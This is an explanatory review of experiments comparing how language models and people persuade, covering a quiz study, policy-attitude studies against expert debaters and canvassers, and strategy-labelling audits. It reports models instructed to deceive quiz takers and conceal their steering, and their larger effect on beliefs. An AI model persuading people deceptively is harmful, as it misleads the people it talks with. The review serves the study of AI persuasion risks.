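# How language models and people persuade: strategies compared in controlled experiments

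## What is compared when a model and a person are both told to persuade?

Research on persuasion by large language models (LLMs) uses experiments to measure how much a conversation with a chatbot changes what people believe, prefer or do. LLMs are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they produce text in reply to text. Psychologists had studied persuasion between people for decades before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Since 2023, researchers have also given models and people the same task of persuading a stranger to choose a particular quiz answer, support a policy position or make a donation, and compared how well each does.

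"Persuasion" has a fairly strict meaning in this work. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) count only intentional attempts to move someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a direction fixed beforehand, and they require a measurement on people. They treat a reader's judgment that a message sounds persuasive as only a proxy, because the message may not have changed anyone's mind. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) adds that persuasion does not coerce and that it works through symbols, usually language. A model's intention is an instruction that researchers write into its prompt, the text it receives before the conversation starts. The persuader is the model or person with the job of changing a mind, and the persuadee is the participant whose answer, attitude or donation the researchers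 measure.

A persuader's strategy is the means it uses, such as supplying facts, appealing to emotion, tailoring the argument to what it knows about the persuadee, or deceiving. Style is the manner, above all how long the messages are and how certain they sound. Two sample chats about the painter Edvard Munch show the difference. Asked whether Munch was famous for *The Scream* or *The Ballet of the Swan*, a human persuader wrote that he or she knew Munch well and that he had painted *The Scream*. Claude wrote that it was "definitely" *The Scream*, described the face and the orange sky, and added that the picture had sold for about 120 million. The person claimed personal knowledge while Claude gave facts, which is a difference of strategy. Claude also wrote more, which is a difference of style. Strategy and style can vary independently, since a persuader can state one fact with certainty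 or hedge ten. In practice, though, a message with more facts is nearly always longer, which causes much of the disagreement about why models persuade.

### The quiz experiment

The Munch chats come from *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025). For their main study, in February 2025, they recruited 1,242 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They randomly assigned 354 people to be persuaders and 888 to be quiz takers. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 with Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

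Everyone in the quiz faced ten questions with two possible answers each, from three sets of 18:

- Trivia questions were true-or-false statements, for example that Ederle is the last name of the first man to swim the English Channel. (False: Gertrude Ederle was the first woman to do it.)
- Illusion questions paired a real answer with an invented one. Which civilization lacked a written language, the Incan or the "Shiamesh"? There were no Shiamesh.
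- Forecasting questions had no answer yet, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks than on the day of the quiz.

For each question, the persuader saw a hidden tag with an instruction to steer the quiz taker toward the right answer or the wrong one, with equal probability. Arguing for the answer known to be right is truthful persuasion, and arguing for the one known to be wrong is deceptive persuasion. Quiz takers normally met both from the same partner. The persuader also saw the correct answer or, for forecasts, the trend of the previous two weeks. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that the advice "may or may not be helpful", but not which kind of partner they had or whether it was steering them toward the right answer. The two took turns, wrote at least two messages each, and had between two and three minutes per question. Liu and colleagues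 forbade web search and AI tools.

All participants received £5. The 50 most persuasive human persuaders, the 50 most accurate quiz takers with a partner, and the 25 most accurate who worked alone each received another £10. The persuaders were therefore incentivized human persuaders, meaning they could earn extra for succeeding and not only for taking part, although the bonus would go to only about one in seven of them.

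Instead of a prize, Claude was given a prompt that described the task as a role-play with a consenting partner, permitted lying, and forbade it ever to reveal which way it was steering. The prompt also told Claude to write concise, rather casual messages with occasional typos. These chats therefore show Claude's style only when it is told to be brief and informal.

In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues replaced Claude with DeepSeek v3, a model from a Chinese company, and replaced the forecasting questions with questions on personal finance and conspiracy theories. They recruited 559 new quiz takers but no new human persuaders. To compare DeepSeek with people, they used the human results from the first study on the trivia and illusion questions, which both studies included. Quiz takers were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so differences between the samples could affect this comparison.

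### Compliance and accuracy

Liu and colleagues score each quiz taker in two ways:

compliance rate = answers that match the persuader's target ÷ questions answered with a persuader

accuracy = correct answers ÷ questions answered

A person who gets four of five truthful questions right and falls for two of five deceptive ones has a compliance rate of (4 + 2) ÷ 10, or 60%. Their accuracy is (4 + 3) ÷ 10, or 70%, because they got the other three deceptive questions right. The two scores are equal on truthful questions and add up to 100% on deceptive ones.

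This relation does not hold for forecasts, because nobody could know the right answer at the time. Liu and colleagues treated the answer that continued the recent trend as correct when measuring compliance, then waited two weeks and used the real outcome to measure accuracy. The trend-based answer was right for 14 of the 18 questions.

Some compliance would happen without any persuasion. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, so a quiz taker who ignored every message would still "comply" with a truthful persuader about 70% of the time and with a deceptive one about 30% of the time. When truthful and deceptive tags are split evenly, the expected overall rate for someone who never reads the chat is 50% regardless of how much they know, because if *p* is the share of questions they would get right alone, the rate is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½. The overall compliance rates in the main study,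 67.5% with Claude and 59.9% with human persuaders, are therefore best compared with 50%, not zero. For accuracy, the baseline is the score of the people who worked alone, which can be subtracted directly.

Because baseline accuracy was 70.2%, truthful persuasion can raise it by at most about 30 points, while deceptive persuasion can lower it by 70, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, avoided this problem in a similar two-choice task by choosing harder questions, which a test group of 90 students got right 47% of the time. They also had participants answer all 30 questions and rate their confidence before discussing five of them with an advisor, so they could record whether each person switched to the advisor's answer and how much their confidence changed. Liu and colleagues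 did not collect answers before the chat, so they can show that a group's answers shifted but cannot identify which individuals changed their minds.

### Attitudes on a 0 to 100 scale

Opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so researchers mostly measure how much they change. In the expert-persuader experiments, the four studies in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked persuadees how far they agreed with a British policy stance before and after a text conversation. Each time, they measured agreement as the average of three ratings from 0 to 100.

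The change from before to after is not yet the effect of persuasion. People may answer differently simply because someone asks them twice, or because a pleasant chat has left them in an agreeable mood. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore assigned some persuadees to an active control, a conversation of similar form on a neutral topic, in this case a chat with ChatGPT-4o about something other than politics. The effect is what remains after subtraction:

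effect = (after − before, with a persuader) − (after − before, in the active control)

If agreement rises from 40 to 52 with a persuader and from 40 to 42 in the control group, the effect is 10 percentage points (pp). The published estimates come from a regression that estimates this effect more precisely. It predicts the later rating from the earlier one, the issue, the group and the number of conversations the persuadee has already had, and it allows for differences between individual persuaders and persuadees. According to Noels and colleagues, many other studies use a control group that receives no message. This accounts for opinions that drift by themselves, but it doesn't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of receiving any message.

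A shift of 10 pp is an average, so it could mean that everybody moved ten points or that one person in ten crossed the whole scale. It is not comparable to a 10 pp difference in compliance, which is a difference in how often people gave a particular answer. Donations are measured on another scale. In the fundraising study among the expert-persuader experiments, persuadees could donate any part of a £1 bonus, so one percentage point is a penny.

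### Who the human persuaders are

Whether a model is "more persuasive than humans" depends heavily on which humans it is compared with. The least demanding comparison is with crowd workers who are paid to take part but get no reward for persuading anyone. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had participants debate either another participant or GPT-4 and compared agreement afterwards. Liu and colleagues count that study among those without a reward for success, and they argue that unmotivated opponents can make a model look better than it is. Their own human persuaders were similar crowd workers but were offered a prize for success. Other researchers compare texts rather than conversations. The survey by Noels and colleagues includes tests of model-written messages against vaccine appeals from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and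 against the work of professional political consultants. Hackenburg and colleagues made the most demanding comparisons. They tested models against ordinary Prolific workers, then the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers (people who raise money or support by talking to strangers) paid £140 an hour, and 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions.

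### How researchers find out which strategy works

A difference in compliance or attitude shows whether the model or the person was more persuasive, but not what made the difference. Researchers have three ways to investigate why.

Researchers can assign strategies at random. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. In each persuasive conversation, the model's prompt contained a randomly assigned strategy, such as telling stories, recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, or supplying facts and evidence (the information strategy). Because the assignment was random, a difference between the groups is an effect of the instruction. Of the three methods, only this one shows cause and effect by itself, but it tests the instruction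 together with everything else the instruction changes. Under the information strategy, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 fact-checkable claims per conversation (statements specific enough to check against sources), compared with fewer than ten under the other prompts, so the persuadees who got a story also got fewer of these claims. In the expert-persuader experiments, the people chose their own approach and reported it afterwards, so the best causal evidence on strategy concerns models only.

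Researchers can code transcripts from both models and people by counting words or claims, or by having readers or another model label the tactics in each message. The counts can be fairly reliable. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o's counts of the claims in each conversation had a correlation of 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Coding shows what the persuaders did, which may be quite different from what worked. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) used a model to flag manipulative cues in conversations about public policy, then compared the flags with changes in belief. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change, while maligning other people was associated with more. Neither result shows that the tactic caused the difference, since a model may well appeal to guilt because the persuadee is already refusing.

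The remaining method is to ask the people being persuaded what they noticed. In the fundraising study, Hackenburg and colleagues had them rate their partner on 14 statements covering seven tactics, such as stirring emotion or explaining what a donation would achieve. The model scored higher than the canvassers on all 14. It seems unlikely that it really used every tactic more, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the uniform result may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. Such ratings are evidence of what people perceived, and people can be wrong about much simpler things. In the quiz experiment, among quiz takers who had a human partner and made a guess, 51% thought they had been talking to an AI.

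### Mediation analysis

Several explanations for the models' advantage rest on mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate feature. Having Claude rather than a person as a partner changes some feature of the chat, and that feature is associated with more compliance. The analyst estimates each of these two links and multiplies the estimates to get the indirect effect. The rest of the total effect is the direct effect, which covers every route that nobody measured.

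Liu and colleagues tried this with word count, among other features. Using Claude as the persuader raised the total word count by about 622, and each additional word was associated with about 0.011 points more compliance. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives an indirect effect of 6.5 points, with an uncertainty range from just below zero to about 12. When they analyzed five features of the text together, the estimate for word count fell to 4.8 and was not distinguishable from zero.

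The second link is the weak point because the experiment randomized who talked to Claude but not how many words anyone wrote. A curious quiz taker may ask more questions, get longer answers and also be more willing to change their mind, and the analysis would then attribute the effect of curiosity to the number of words. A measured feature can also reflect the effect of an unmeasured one, as Liu and colleagues say of their own results, which they label exploratory. Researchers can get around this by manipulating the feature directly. Hackenburg and colleagues came close when they limited a model's messages to the length and speed of a human debater's, though such a limit reduces words, pace and facts all at once.

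## How do models and people argue differently?

The amount of text is the easiest difference to measure. For the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues counted the words and scored the readability of everything the persuaders wrote, treating the conversation about each question as one chat. They had 3,414 chats from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3,598 from DeepSeek v3 and 3,107 from human persuaders.

| Average per chat | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek v3 | Human persuaders |
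| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words | 69.9 | 51.1 | 14.2 |
| Messages | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Words per sentence | 10.9 | 9.2 | 5.4 |
| Difficult words | 17.6 | 13.5 | 2.4 |
| Difficult words as a share of all words | 26% | 28% | 18% |
| Reading grade | 8.2 | 7.1 | 3.5 |

Models and people send almost the same number of messages, so the gap in total words comes from message length. Messages are roughly 31 words long for Claude, 20 for DeepSeek and 7 for people.

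One of the easier questions illustrates how the models used their extra words. It asked whether New Zealand or the invented "New Tasmania" lies southeast of Australia, and the persuaders had to steer their partners toward the right answer. The human persuader's partner already suspected New Zealand. The persuader replied that it "sounds better" and, when asked how confident they were, wrote "very". Claude's partner thought New Zealand was to the northeast. Claude placed it "across the tasman sea", pointed out that New Tasmania "isn't even a real place", described where to look on a map and suggested checking Google Maps, which would have broken the quiz's rule against web searches. DeepSeek explained that Tasmania is part of Australia, then called New Zealand "the clear choice here". Both models gave a reason for their answer and explained why the other was wrong, while the person simply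 endorsed the right answer. The comparison is a little unfair to the person, whose partner needed less convincing.

### Why the models' text is harder to read

Claude used more than seven times as many difficult words as people did, mostly because it wrote five times as much. Difficult words made up 26% of Claude's text, compared with 18% of people's.

The reading grade is the Flesch-Kincaid score, an estimate of how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

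grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Claude's sentences were 5.5 words longer than people's, which by this formula accounts for about 2.2 of the 4.7 grades between them. Longer words account for the rest. The formula was designed in 1975 for US Navy personnel and gives odd results for short messages. The one-word message "very" scores grade 8.4, about the same as Claude's average, because it has two syllables. Scores for 14-word chats are therefore noisy. There is still little doubt that Claude's chats score higher than people's, because there are more than 3,000 chats from each kind of persuader and three other readability indices rank them in the same order. But these indices are based only on the length of words and sentences, so they don't measure how hard the arguments were to follow.

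People scored higher on lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total (0.88 for people, 0.79 for Claude). This probably also reflects length, since anyone who writes 70 words will repeat "the" and "is" more often than someone who writes 14. Claude and people did not differ detectably in how positive or negative their wording was, but people hedged more, with words such as "maybe".

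### The debates with GPT-4

People sometimes write more than models do. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, participants argued randomly assigned sides of topics such as school uniforms in three stages: four minutes for an opening, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. They wrote more than GPT-4, at least partly because the prompt limited the model to one or two sentences per stage.

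GPT-4's texts were shorter than people's but still harder to read, as measured by Flesch Reading Ease. This score is calculated from the same two quantities as the reading grade, but a higher score means easier text. The models' text was therefore harder to read than people's in both experiments, although it was longer in one and shorter in the other.

Salvi and colleagues also ran the debates through LIWC-22, a program that counts words in psychological and grammatical categories. GPT-4 scored much higher on "Analytic", LIWC's measure of logical and formal thinking, while people used "I" and "you" more. These results are related because the Analytic score is based on small grammatical words, with articles and prepositions raising it and pronouns lowering it. The prompt told GPT-4 not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first, which would reduce its use of "you" and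 so raise its Analytic score without making its arguments more logical.

A separate analysis of the strategies in the debates provides better evidence. GPT-4 relied heavily on reasoning and factual knowledge. People appealed more to what they had in common with their opponents, expressed more support and trust, and told more stories. Some GPT-4 and human debaters received personal data about their opponents, but this barely changed the features that LIWC measured. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew their claim that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with such data than without it.

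In 2024, Carlos Carrasco-Farré compared arguments by models and people for the cognitive effort they demand and for their moral and emotional language. According to *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026), the analysis found that the models used more complex grammar and engaged more deeply with moral language. The finding about grammar agrees with the readability scores. The finding about moral language suggests that models don't argue from facts alone, though an argument about fairness or harm can still be carefully reasoned.

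Participants could often tell when they were debating an AI. About three in four of those who debated GPT-4 correctly said that it was an AI. In the quiz experiment, the figure was 91% for Claude and 92% for DeepSeek, even though the models had been prompted to include typos and use an informal tone. With human partners, participants in both experiments did no better than chance. Participants had therefore noticed something distinctive about the models' messages, but we can't tell whether it was the length, the vocabulary or the speed.

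### Against experienced debaters

Most of the people in these comparisons were crowd workers with a few minutes to type. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) instead set Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, against 20 experienced debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates, where one side argues for a motion and the other against it. Each debate had six turns. Five raters judged each debate without knowing who had taken part, choosing a winner and scoring the performances from 0 to 100 on 11 dimensions of quality.

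The model won 51.2% of the time. If that is the share of all 500 verdicts, the split was 256 to 244, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The model ranked sixth out of 21 on average score, ahead of 15 of the 20 people. That ranking is fairly uncertain, because 100 debates among 20 people is only about five each.

When the dimensions were scored separately, the model generally did better on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality. The two sides scored about the same on most dimensions of substance, including evidence, originality and how convincing the case was. The model's advantage over people who know how to build a case was therefore mainly in presentation. This is a smaller difference than the one between Claude and the quiz persuaders, who often gave no reason at all.

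The ratings measure raters' impressions, however, so two sides with equal scores for evidence may have cited very different numbers of facts. Raters' own opinions also tended to move toward the side they had named as the winner, whether model or human. Raters who were being persuaded by one side may have scored it more generously on everything.

### Naming the strategies

Word counts can't distinguish a story from a statistic of the same length, so researchers use a taxonomy, a list of named strategies with a definition of each. A person or a model reads every message and labels it with the strategies that fit.

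Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, labelled messages from games between models. The games come from Bayesian persuasion, a branch of game theory in which a sender decides how much information to reveal, as a prosecutor does when choosing which tests to order before a trial, and a receiver updates their beliefs and then acts. The games used 475 claims from existing collections of debates and arguments. One model argued for a claim over one or three rounds, and a receiver model, usually Llama 3.1 8B, then chose one of seven positions, from strong opposition to strong support.

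A model then picked the three main strategies in the senders' messages. For both small and large senders, the most common were evidence (facts), credibility (signs that a source deserves trust) and impact (the consequences of accepting the claim). The larger senders' messages changed more in meaning from one round to the next.

Cheng and You conclude that models rely mainly on strategies related to information. This fits the GPT-4 debates, but it is weaker evidence about how models differ from people, because Cheng and You didn't label any human-written messages for comparison. The game may also have encouraged these strategies, since its setup calls for the sender to persuade by supplying information.

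### Techniques that nobody asked for

Poungpeth and colleagues looked for the same kinds of strategy in ordinary conversations, where nobody had told the model to change anyone's mind. They call this "spontaneous persuasion". It falls outside Noels and colleagues' stricter definition, which covers only intentional attempts. Poungpeth and colleagues also note that a message can contain a persuasive technique without being persuasive.

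The researchers took ten popular posts from each of four Reddit forums, covering mental health, marketing, politics and simple explanations of difficult subjects, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. One model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as venting, correcting or asking for facts. A separately prompted model played the assistant. They used five models as the assistant, each with two prompts, one that only requested the next reply and one that told the model to be persuasive. This produced 6,000 conversations (40 questions × 15 styles × 5 models × 2 prompts). For comparison, they collected 372 of the most upvoted human comments on the original posts.

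All but three of the 7,657 model replies in the audit's main analysis contained at least one of the 40 techniques on the list, compared with 63.4% of the Reddit comments. The largest difference was in logical appeal, or leading the reader through a line of reasoning, which appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the comments. Framing, which presents a matter in a particular light, appeared in 34.3% of the replies and about 5% of the comments. The models also cited evidence more often and asked more questions that invited the user to reflect.

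People used negative emotion more often than models did, by 10.3 percentage points, and testimony from non-experts more often, by 7.8 points. People also occasionally appealed to what others would approve of, pressed for a quick decision or made threats. Threats never appeared in the models' replies. Compliments were about equally common in both groups.

The models' techniques depended much more on the subject than on the user's manner. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health but only 19.6% of replies overall. Logical appeal was the most common technique whether the simulated user argued, vented or asked for facts. Among the models, Claude Sonnet 4 used the most logic and evidence, GPT-5 stood out for framing, and Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, offered more affirmation and positive emotion. Qwen3's mix of techniques was the closest to that of the Reddit comments,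 although no model's was very close.

The models in the audit gave more encouragement than people did and tried harder to present themselves as being on the user's side, whereas in the GPT-4 debates people expressed more support than the model. The different settings could easily explain this. GPT-4 was an opponent in a debate with one or two sentences per turn, while the assistants in the audit were answering requests for help, a quarter of which came from a mental health forum. So people aren't warmer than models in general, but both studies support the claim that models do more explaining.

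Poungpeth and colleagues connect their results with the elaboration likelihood model, a theory developed in the 1980s by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. In this theory, people persuaded by the central route weigh the arguments, while those persuaded by the peripheral route rely on cues such as emotion or the speaker's standing. The audit places models nearer the central route and people nearer the peripheral one. But the theory is about how readers process a message, which can't be determined from the text alone. An inattentive reader may take a long list of reasons as a sign of strength without weighing any of them, so that even the evidence works as a peripheral cue.

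### How far to trust the labels

The audit's figures depend first on what counts as a technique. The labelling instructions gave an explanation of how nicotine patches reduce cravings as an example of a logical appeal. By that standard, almost any clear explanation counts as persuasion, so the figure of nearly 100% largely reflects how often chatbots answer questions with explanations.

Another problem is that the two experts who independently labelled 53 of the models' replies did not always agree. Kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.85 when pooled across all the decisions, but 0.60 when averaged across techniques, which counts rare techniques as much as common ones. The experts evidently agreed about the common techniques and much less about some of the rare ones, so findings about logical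 appeal are more reliable than findings about, say, reciprocity.

Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the full set, naming up to three techniques in each reply. Poungpeth and colleagues had checked its labels against the experts' and accepted a label if either expert had used it. On the models' replies, its accuracy was 98.1% but its precision was only 58.3%. Accuracy here normally means that at least one of the three guesses was right, and precision is the share of guesses that were right. If so, about four in ten of Gemini's labels matched neither expert's. GPT-4o did much better at counting factual claims, where its counts closely tracked those of professional fact-checkers. Counting claims seems easier for a model than identifying persuasive techniques.

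The comparison between models and people also depends on whether the labeller makes the same errors on both. Gemini's accuracy on the Reddit comments was only 73.3%. If it missed techniques there that it would have caught in a chatbot's reply, some of the gap between 63.4% and nearly 100% comes from labelling errors. I don't expect this to explain a threefold difference in logical appeal, but it could explain some of the smaller differences. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the five models studied, so it labelled its own replies as well.

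The quiz experiment has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues asked a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to list the repetitive features of each persuader's language. It listed an average of 3.1 for people, 5.3 for the older Claude and 5.7 for DeepSeek. They argue that grader bias is unlikely to explain differences this large, but the differences may simply reflect length. Over ten questions, a human persuader wrote about 140 words and the older Claude about 700, so the grader had far more text in which to find Claude's habits. When Liu and colleagues instead measured the share of words that a persuader had already used with the same partner, the older Claude and people were almost level, at 44.5% and 43.4%.

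Fixed rules avoid some of these difficulties. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, score a text on 15 dimensions, including evidence, politeness and urgency, mostly with word lists and simple patterns. The dimensions fall under Aristotle's three kinds of appeal, to reason, character and emotion. Most of the underlying features receive a score of

score = 1 − e^(−0.5*r*)

where *r* is the number of matches per 100 words or punctuation marks. Two matches per 100 give 0.63, and further matches add less and less. Anyone can trace a score back to the words that produced it, and the same text always gets the same score. A long text also gains nothing from its length alone.

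Very short texts are still hard to score. In a 14-word chat, like those of the human quiz persuaders, one matching word gives a density of about 7 and a score of 0.97. In a 70-word chat by Claude, the same word gives a score of about 0.51. Word lists also count words that are used in a different sense. Liu and colleagues suspected this of their own list of emphatic words, which included "so", "right" and "well". Gong and colleagues warn that a high evidence score shows only that a text appears to contain evidence. An invented statistic scores as high as a real one. Most labelling by people or models has the same problem unless someone checks the facts.

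### What the prompts explain

Researchers shape a model's style through the prompt. In the quiz prompt, they told Claude and DeepSeek to write brief, casual messages, skip greetings and adapt to their partner's tone, all of which favors short, simple messages. Claude still wrote five times as much as people, at a reading level more than four grades higher, so the prompt can't have created that gap and probably narrowed it. But it may well have created other differences. In one of the sample chats, a human persuader opened with "Hi Partner", the kind of greeting the models had been told to skip. Any lack of friendliness in the models' messages is therefore poor evidence of how they write without such instructions.

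In the GPT-4 debates, by contrast, the prompt made the model's texts shorter than people's and probably reduced its use of "you". The difference in length is therefore almost no evidence about GPT-4 itself. The model's preference for facts over stories is harder to attribute to the prompt, although one or two sentences leave little room for a story.

People had instructions and constraints too. The quiz persuaders had two or three minutes per question, including their partner's reply time, and had to type everything. Their seven-word messages show what crowd workers do under those conditions. With four minutes for an opening statement and a format that calls for arguments, similar people wrote more than GPT-4 did, and the experienced debaters matched Llama on most points of substance.

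The audit offers a more direct test, because Poungpeth and colleagues changed the assistant's prompt while keeping the models and opening questions the same. When the models were told to persuade, logical appeal rose from 68.9% to 77.4% and framing rose by 18.4 percentage points, so the models relied even more on what they already did most. Questions that invited the user to reflect fell by 17.6 points, to 3.7%. This shift depends on the prompt's wording, however. The persuasive prompt described the model as an expert in simplifying complex information and told it to convince the user that its answer was correct, which is close to asking for explanations. A prompt that described a friend or a fundraiser might have produced a different mix of strategies.

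## Do models out-persuade skilled people by making more factual claims?

The quiz persuaders were crowd workers who sent about seven words at a time, so the models' lead over them is weak evidence that models can out-persuade skilled, prepared people. In Studies 1 to 3 of the expert-persuader experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with people who were more skilled, better prepared and better paid. The models out-persuaded every group. They also made far more factual claims than any group did, and the researchers argue that this explains much of the lead. Several of their findings support this explanation, but one of the most important doesn't fit it well.

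### The conversations

In each live text chat, the persuader had to raise the persuadee's agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, such as keeping the monarchy, banning social media for under-16s or raising the state pension age. Every position included a downside. For example, the immigration position was that the UK should allow more immigrants, "even if it puts a strain on public services".

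A web application matched persuadees with a persuader as they arrived, without telling them whether it was a person or a model. The two sides took strict turns, up to ten in total, and the persuadee could leave after the second. The median conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. To keep AI-written text out of the human chats, Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting. They also stopped human persuaders from typing while waiting for a reply. People therefore had to write every message themselves after reading the last one, which limited how much they could write.

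The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers instructed all of them to use the information strategy, because it had worked best for models in the 2025 experiments, but let the people argue however they liked.

### Four groups of people

Study 1 included two groups of laypeople and a group of competitive debaters, and Study 3 included professional canvassers. Each group held roughly 1,000 conversations. The effects in the table are shifts in agreement compared with the active control.

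| Group | Pay | Preparation | Effect (pp) | Models' lead (pp) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople (132) | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople (87) | £24 an hour; about £8 bonus per conversation; prizes of £250 to £1,000 for the top four | 4 days' notice; 3 hours of practice in a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters (56) | £30 an hour; about £8.50 bonus per conversation; the same prizes | 21 days' notice; about 8 paid hours of research; 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
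| Professional canvassers (19) | £140 an hour; the same prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The last two columns add up to about 13 in every row because each group is compared with the same average for the models, taken over all three studies. Each lead is uncertain by about 1.5 points either way, so chance is very unlikely to explain any of them.

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited the selected laypeople through a tournament before Study 1. Over three weeks and four rounds, 1,154 Prolific workers held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of 2,634 persuadees, and the most persuasive workers in each round advanced to the next. The idea came from forecasting tournaments, where a small number of "superforecasters" consistently beat everyone else. The selected laypeople's effect was later 2.5 points larger than that of the random laypeople. They had also practised more and earned more,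 so selection may explain only part of that difference.

The bonus per conversation was £15 multiplied by the ratio of the persuader's effect to the model's, so someone half as persuasive as the model would earn £7.50. The canvassers did not receive this bonus, but their hourly pay was much higher.

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and had competed for 8.9 years on average. They voted on the ten positions, picking the ones they expected to argue most persuasively, and every other group had to use the same ones, so the choice of topics should have favored the debaters if it favored anyone. Their effect was 3.6 points larger than that of the random laypeople, while the models' effect was 8.2 points larger.

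The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, yet they did about as well as the selected laypeople. Typing to a stranger may use only some of the skills they rely on at work.

### Could one exceptional person match the models?

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in Studies 1 and 2, because a group average could mask a few people who are as persuasive as the models. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 percentage points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the models in those studies.

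This is weaker evidence than it looks. Most people held between eight and 25 conversations, so an ordinary persuader could get a high score by chance if several of their partners were easy to persuade. The statistical method reduces this risk by pulling each person's estimate toward their group's average, but that would also lower the estimate of an exceptional persuader. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the models' average in a standard one-sided test. If everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the models, about 16 should have passed by chance. These results show no sign of a person who can reliably out-persuade the models, though a single exceptional persuader could have gone undetected.

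The models led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Their lead depended mostly on how much the persuadee agreed at the start. It was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of agreement and 3.7 points for those at the 75th, who had less room to move up the scale. It was also somewhat larger for people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points versus 5.4). This is consistent with the models persuading people by informing them, since people who know less have more to learn.

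### Coaching the debaters

For Study 2, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back to learn from the models that had out-persuaded them, and 43 returned. Until then, nobody had told them how persuasive they had been. Over two four-hour sessions, they could chat with the AI, read its instructions and review their own earlier conversations, each marked with how far the persuadee's opinion had moved. At any point in an old conversation, they could see what the model would have written in their place. They then argued for the same positions again.

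The debaters did change how they wrote. Their messages grew by 19%, or about ten words, and they made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. But their effect on persuadees rose by only 1.0 pp, with an uncertainty range from −0.5 to 2.5, so the rise may be due to chance. The coached debaters' effect of 9.7 pp was still the largest of any human group. (The difference from the 8.3 in the table is 1.4 rather than 1.0 because the table's figure comes from a regression that also includes Study 3.)

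The debaters trailed the models tested in the same study by 6.0 points before coaching and by 4.1 points after it. The debaters gained only about one point, so roughly half of the narrowing seems to come from the models doing slightly worse in Study 2. Even the one-point gain could come from extra practice, because Study 2 had no group of returning debaters who went without coaching.

After studying the models' method for eight hours, the debaters made 54% more claims but became almost no more persuasive. This is only weak evidence against the idea that claims persuade, because the debaters still made far fewer claims than the models. The increase was about 1.6 claims, which implies that they went from roughly three per conversation to between four and five, compared with about 37 for the models.

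### Slowing the model down

The other half of Study 2 tested the opposite change by limiting the AI persuader to the length and speed of a debater's replies. In Study 1, the debaters wrote an average of 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds over each, while the models wrote 294 words and began to reply in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a difference in throughput, the amount of text a persuader produces in a given time.

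The delay was simple to impose. The software made the model wait for a random time that averaged about 92 seconds. Length was harder, because models follow instructions about word counts only loosely, and some kept writing too much while others wrote too little. Each day, the researchers therefore gave each model a new target that would correct its average so far:

next target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

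Here *E* is the debaters' average of 51 words, *M* is the model's average up to that day, and *p* is the share of the conversations already collected. If a model has averaged 57 words after half the conversations, its next target is (51 − 28.5) ÷ 0.5, or 45 words. The final average was about 55 words. The method matches only the average, so single messages could still be much longer or shorter than a debater's.

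The constraint removed the models' lead over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 percentage points (range −1.7 to 1.6). The unconstrained models beat the constrained ones by 4.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the people being persuaded to a constrained or unconstrained model, so the constraint caused this loss, whatever role factual claims played.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, describes Study 2 as adding boosts for the people and handicaps for the AI until the two were level. That describes the design fairly, but coaching the debaters narrowed the gap by only about one point, while constraining the models narrowed it by about four. Without coaching, the debaters would probably have trailed the constrained models by about a point.

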